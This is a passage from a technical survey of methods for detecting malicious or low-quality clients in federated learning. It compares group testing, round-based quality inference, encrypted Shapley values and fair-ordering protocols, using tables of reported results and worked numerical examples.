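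FedIF's main advantage is speed. Scoring and combining the updates took about 0.2 seconds per round, compared with 71 to 92 seconds for AFedSV. Tang and colleagues' implementation of AFedSV may explain part of this gap, because ten participants form only 1,024 coalitions. "Robust" in the title refers to the accuracy of the trained model. The experiments do not test whether the scores stay the same when training is repeated, or whether the bad clients had the lowest scores.

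### What an error costs

The same error in a score has different consequences for payment and for exclusion. Suppose an honest client's value averages 2 points per round, with an independent random error in each round whose standard deviation is also 2 points. Over 20 rounds, the client's expected total is 40 points, with a standard deviation of 8.9. If a company pays the client in proportion to this total, the payment will typically be off by about 22%, because errors in different rounds partly cancel out. The company can also correct the payment later.

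If the server instead permanently excludes any client whose value falls below zero, the errors no longer cancel out. The client's value has a 16% chance of falling below zero in each round, and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 20 rounds. The model then loses the client's future contributions, perhaps including the only examples of some class. A client whose value averages 10 points with the same error would almost never be excluded. An unstable score therefore most harms honest clients close to the threshold, such as those with rare or duplicate data.

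Averaging over rounds, as in FedIF, makes such mistakes less likely. After many rounds, it multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √(γ/(2 − γ)), which is 0.42 for γ = 0.3. But it also delays detection, as with S-FedAvg. The table continues the example with an attacker that first behaves like the honest client and then sends updates with an average value of −2.

| Weight of the latest value (γ) | Chance that the honest client is below zero in a given round | Harmful updates before the attacker's average score is below zero |
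|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 16% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2 |
| 0.1 | less than 0.001% | 7 |

Moderate averaging works well in this example. With γ = 0.3 instead of 1, false alarms become about 18 times rarer, and the server needs only one more harmful update to detect the attacker. Reducing γ to 0.1 almost eliminates false alarms but lets the attacker send seven harmful updates. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, a client takes part once in ten rounds on average, so seven updates take about 70 rounds of training. Tang and colleagues chose γ by the accuracy of the trained model, which differed by less than three points between the values they tried. They did not measure the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed.

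Averaging reduces only errors that change from round to round. If the validation set contains too few examples of an honest client's rare class, the client's value may be −1 on average in every round. Its score then settles at −1 whatever γ is, and more averaging makes the server more likely to exclude the client.

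## Detection when updates are hidden or no server is trusted

Nearly all the detectors described so far, including FedSV, need a server that sees every client's update. Clients may have good reason not to share their updates, because the server can sometimes reconstruct training data from them. Secure aggregation prevents this. In a typical scheme, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each altered update looks random, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds up the updates, so it learns only the sum.

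### Why secure aggregation blocks Shapley values

The server could ask smaller groups of clients to aggregate securely and then test each group's model, but it can't choose the groups freely without exposing individual updates. To measure what client C adds to A and B, it needs the sum of all three updates and the sum of A's and B's. The difference is C's update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Leave-one-out has the same problem. Testing many random coalitions also exposes the updates, because once the server has as many independent sums as there are clients, it can solve for every update using simultaneous equations.

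A server that respects the clients' privacy must therefore make do with a few sums or calculate with numbers it cannot read.

### Testing overlapping groups

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, use a few carefully chosen groups. They borrow the idea from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from several people and a negative result clears all of them. (Wang and colleagues' estimator of the same name calculates differences between Shapley values, which FedGT does not do.)

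In the smallest example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. The table shows what the server can infer if the tests make no errors and each client independently has a 20% chance of being malicious. The last three columns give the probability that a client is malicious.

| Group 1 (clients 1, 2, 4) | Group 2 (clients 2, 3, 5) | Clients 1 and 4, each | Client 2 | Clients 3 and 5, each |
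|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contaminated | Clean | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Contaminated | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | 32% | 66% | 32% |

If both groups are contaminated, client 2 is the main suspect because it belongs to both. But there is still a 34% chance that it is honest, and the server can't be sure that any client is honest. No matter how the server adds or subtracts the two sums, the result contains the updates of at least three clients.

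In the main experiments, 15 clients form eight groups of four. The method works as follows:

1. The server tests each group's model on 100 labelled examples and summarises the weights of its last layer in one number.
2. It sorts the groups into clusters with similar results.
3. It declares the cluster with the best average performance clean and all other groups contaminated.
4. It calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming that 5% of the test results are wrong.
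5. It excludes the suspects. One version uses a threshold that gives equal weight to missed attackers and false alarms. The other estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and excludes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious.

No combination of the eight sums contains fewer than four clients' updates. Each client therefore has the same privacy as it would under secure aggregation among four clients, instead of 15.

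Xhemrishi and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, malicious clients labelled one class as another, such as horses as deer or melanomas as harmless moles. In the second, they shifted every label to the next class. The table gives results in per cent with five attackers among the 15 clients. Attack success is the share of horses or melanomas that the model assigns to the attackers' chosen class. RFA, the geometric-median method, also works under secure aggregation.

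| Data and attack | Measure | No defence | RFA | FedGT, threshold | FedGT, estimated number | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses as deer | Attack success | 38.4 | 25.2 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, horses as deer | Accuracy | 78.1 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels shifted | Accuracy | 49.1 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 71.7 | 80.9 |
| Skin images, melanomas as moles | Attack success | 38.7 | 38.5 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
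| Skin images, melanomas as moles | Accuracy | 60.3 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Skin images, all labels shifted | Accuracy | 42.6 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 58.9 |

FedGT was much better than RFA at stopping attacks on a single class, which change the updates less. On CIFAR-10, RFA was better when attackers shifted every label.

The skin images came from different hospitals and differed strongly between clients. On these images, the threshold version excluded too many honest clients, and in the melanoma test its model was less accurate than one trained without a defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that FedGT flags some honest clients with unusual data, but argue that this can improve the model because such clients may push it towards one answer. A server that treats the flag as proof of malice would still be accusing these clients falsely.

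The third step adds to this risk because it compares groups only with each other. For the skin images, Xhemrishi and colleagues turned off the check for whether all groups belong in one cluster, so the server will normally flag a group as contaminated even when every client is honest. Conversely, if attackers have contaminated every group, the server still labels the best cluster clean. Five attackers placed at random contaminate all eight groups in up to 20% of cases.

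In the single-class attacks, the server also measured performance on the attacked class. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that a server could monitor every class in practice. But with ten classes, 100 examples provide about ten per class, so one changed answer shifts a class's result by about ten percentage points.

In the experiments, the group test ran only once, in the first or fifth round. This adds only about one round of secure aggregation, but an attacker who knows the schedule can behave honestly in that round.

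### Scoring clients by the rounds they join

The server doesn't need special groups if it already picks different clients in each round. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use the fact that it knows whom it picked, although it sees only the sum of their updates. After each round, the server measures the change in the shared model's accuracy on a test set and applies three rules:

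- If the model improved more than in the previous round, this round's clients each gain a point.
- In that case, the previous round's clients each lose a point.
- If the model got worse, this round's clients each lose a point.

Improvements normally shrink as training proceeds, and the first two rules rely on this. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, that suggests the later round had good updates or the earlier round had bad ones. In this invented example, M is malicious.

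| Round | Clients | Change in accuracy, points | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +20 | None |
| 2 | C, M | +8 | C and M lose 1, because round 3 is better |
| 3 | A, C | +10 | A and C gain 1 |
| 4 | B, M | −1 | B and M lose 1 |

M ends with −2, B with −1, C with 0 and A with 1. B did nothing wrong, but its score is low because it shared a round with M. If the server picks clients at random, such bad luck should even out over many rounds.

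Pejó, Tótth and Biczók tested the method on IID digits and CIFAR-10 images for 100 rounds. In one experiment, malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates. With one attacker among five clients, two of which took part in each round, the attacker's average score was between −28 and −31, while honest clients averaged between −3 and −5. With one attacker among 100 clients and ten taking part per round, the gap shrank to between 1.4 and 5.7 points. In that setting, each client took part only about ten times and shared the credit or blame with nine others each time.

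The method was less reliable for free-riders, which sent updates of zero. A single free-rider among 100 clients scored better than the average honest client in two of the four combinations of data set and model.

Pejó and colleagues present this mainly as a privacy leak, which they call a bug in federated learning, because their scores reveal whose data are poor even though nobody sees an individual update. They suggest fixing it by having every client take part in every round, hiding who took part, or adding noise to the updates. The first two measures would make the scores impossible to calculate, and enough noise would make them useless, so the server would also lose its evidence against attackers.

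### Combining the two methods

When a few organisations train a model together, all of them usually take part in every round, so Quality Inference has no changing selection of clients to compare. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) solves this by applying Quality Inference's rules to the groups from FedGT. In every round except the first, the server forms eight overlapping groups of four from 15 clients, following a plan that changes the groups each round. It compares each group with the other seven in the same round and with the groups in the rounds before and after. Each client's points add up over 20 rounds, and a clustering method separates the suspects from the rest.

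The comparison also included a version of FedGT that ran in every round and added up its results. A third method scored each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update, which requires seeing every client's update. The attackers shifted all their labels by one class. The next table gives F1 scores for detecting them, and its last column gives the score from flagging all 15 clients.

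| Data | Attackers | Combined method | Repeated FedGT | Cosine similarity | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Skin images | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Skin images | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
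| Skin images | 7 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The combined method worked well even with non-IID data, where repeated FedGT was sometimes no better than flagging every client. Repeating the group comparisons over multiple rounds mattered a great deal. With five attackers and IID data, comparisons from a single round reached an F1 score of at most 0.74.

Cosine similarity did better on IID data and with few attackers on the skin images. It did much worse on non-IID data with seven attackers, who make up almost half of the clients and so strongly influence the combined update. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the updates, because the combined method uses validation data and cosine similarity does not. Every reported detection test included attackers, so the results do not show how often the method flags a client when all clients are honest.

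Xhemrishi and colleagues also used the scores to rank honest clients by data quality. They changed between 6% and 94% of each client's labels and compared the rankings with the true order. On IID data, the rank correlation was 0.944 for the combined method and 0.996 for leave-one-out, which needs models that secure aggregation hides. The combined method did better than leave-one-out on non-IID CIFAR-10 images (0.791 compared with 0.606) and on the skin images (0.675 compared with 0.582). Repeated FedGT had the lowest correlation in all three cases. They did not compare the rankings with Shapley values, which they considered infeasible to calculate (15 clients form 32,768 coalitions).

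Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that testing in every round weakens privacy. Late in training, a client's model changes little between rounds, so the server can combine sums from neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same round. Two rounds yield 16 sums for 15 clients, which might be enough to reconstruct individual models approximately. The researchers leave the design of safer groups to future work.

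### Shapley values from encrypted models

A server can also test every coalition without reading any model. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server combines a coalition's encrypted models, tests the result and learns only its accuracy. It then uses these accuracies to calculate the federated Shapley value that Wang and colleagues defined in 2020.

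The clients also supply the test data, which may be private patient records. The first version, HESV, encrypts both the models and the test data. The server performs the additions and multiplications in each layer of the network. This kind of encryption handles the nonlinear steps between layers poorly, so after each layer a client decrypts the intermediate result, applies the nonlinear step and returns the encrypted output.

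Multiplying two encrypted numbers is very slow. The second version, SecSV, avoids this by using two servers. It encrypts the models but splits each test record into two random-looking parts, one for each server. Neither server can read the record, but each can multiply its part by the encrypted weights, and adding the two results gives the correct output. SecSV also skips some tests by assuming that if two models both classify an example correctly, their average will too.

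SecSV was 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as HESV, with a limited loss of accuracy in the Shapley values. But it still has to cover every non-empty coalition, and ten clients form 1,023 of them. If the network has three layers and SecSV skips nothing, clients have to decrypt at least 3,069 intermediate results per training round. This may be acceptable when a few hospitals or banks calculate payments after training, but probably not when the goal is to exclude attackers during training.

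The assumptions are a greater obstacle to detecting attackers. Zheng and colleagues assume that the two servers do not collude and that every party follows the protocol, although it may try to learn from the messages it receives. Under these assumptions, the scores could reveal a client with badly labelled training data. But a malicious client could change its own score or another client's by supplying mislabelled test data or by returning false intermediate results when asked to decrypt them. The encryption would make this harder to notice.

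### Drawing joining orders without a trusted server

If the clients trust no server, they must calculate the scores among themselves. With many clients, they have to sample joining orders, and whoever controls the sampling can favour some clients by giving them better positions.

*Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (Chan, Kuang and Xue, 2025) studies how players who distrust each other can generate fair random orders of the players. In the basic protocol, which dates from 1994, each player chooses a random order and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the order until it is revealed and prevents the player from changing it. All players then reveal their orders and combine them into one. The result is random if at least one player chose at random and everyone reveals their order.

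Colluding players can cheat by waiting until the honest player has opened its seal, working out which result would suit them, and having one of them refuse to open. Chan and colleagues show that if all the other players collude, a single refusal is enough to put the honest player in its worst position. But everyone can see the refusal, and each refusal spoils only one order, so the players can limit the damage by averaging over many orders.

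Let C be the number of refusals the colluders can afford, and let Γ be the largest ratio, for any player, between its highest possible marginal contribution and its Shapley value. An honest player receives at least a share 1 − ε of its Shapley value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of orders is the larger of

(8Γ/ε²) × ln(1/δ) and 2CΓ/ε

This guarantee holds even if all other players collude. A second guarantee covers only the honest player's average reward and needs fewer orders. If nobody knows C in advance, the players continue until refusals have affected only a small share of the orders. Colluders who can refuse without limit may prevent the calculation from finishing.

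With ten clients and diminishing returns, Γ is at most 10, because a client contributes most when it joins first, which happens in a tenth of the orders. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 20, the formula gives about 24,000 orders. But Chan and colleagues assume that every player can look up the correct value of any coalition, so ten clients could calculate exact Shapley values from 1,024 coalitions, with no random orders for anyone to manipulate. The protocols are therefore useful only for larger groups.

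Reliable coalition values are hard to get in distributed learning because someone has to build the subset models and test them on data that all clients trust. In the earlier methods, the server did this.

The protocols also require that no player lowers the value of a coalition. This makes sense for sharing a profit but excludes the clients a detector is meant to find. In the game with A, B and C from the introduction, adding the malicious client C to the coalition of A and B lowers its value from 70 to 60 points, so the guarantee does not apply.

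Even where the guarantee applies, it only limits how much honest players can lose, so colluders can still receive more than their Shapley values. For example, if the honest players' Shapley values add up to 90 and the colluders' to 10, then with ε = 0.1 the honest players may receive only 81 in total, leaving 19 for the colluders. If a player doesn't open a seal, it has broken the protocol or perhaps lost its connection, but this isn't evidence of the quality of its updates.

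### Clients that choose their partners

Clients can also protect themselves by choosing whom to train with, without anyone scoring clients for malice or flagging them. In a coalition formation game, each client compares the models it could get in different groups and joins the one whose model suits it best. A grouping is stable if no set of clients would all do better by leaving and training together.

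Researchers in Padua reported in 2025 that a minority of clients with good data may refuse to join everyone else. The table illustrates why with an invented example in which three hospitals have carefully labelled records and seven have many wrong labels. It gives the accuracy each hospital would get on its own patients.

| Grouping | Three hospitals with good data | Seven hospitals with poor data |
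|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 80% | 80% |
| Two separate groups | 85% | 70% |

The three hospitals lose 5 points by joining the others, so they stay apart. Their refusal costs each of the other seven 10 points.

The three hospitals' refusal to join is not evidence of malice, because they withhold a benefit but do not send harmful updates. A server that treated refusal as suspicious might also accuse the most valuable clients in the game. An attacker would rather join, since it can only damage a model that uses its updates.

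The split also does not show that the seven other hospitals are malicious, since their labels may be wrong by accident. In other cases, clients may split into groups only because their patients differ.

The hospitals might still cooperate if those that gain from training together paid those that lose. The three lose a total of 15 points of accuracy and the seven gain a total of 70. If a point is worth the same to every hospital, the seven could compensate the three and still be better off.
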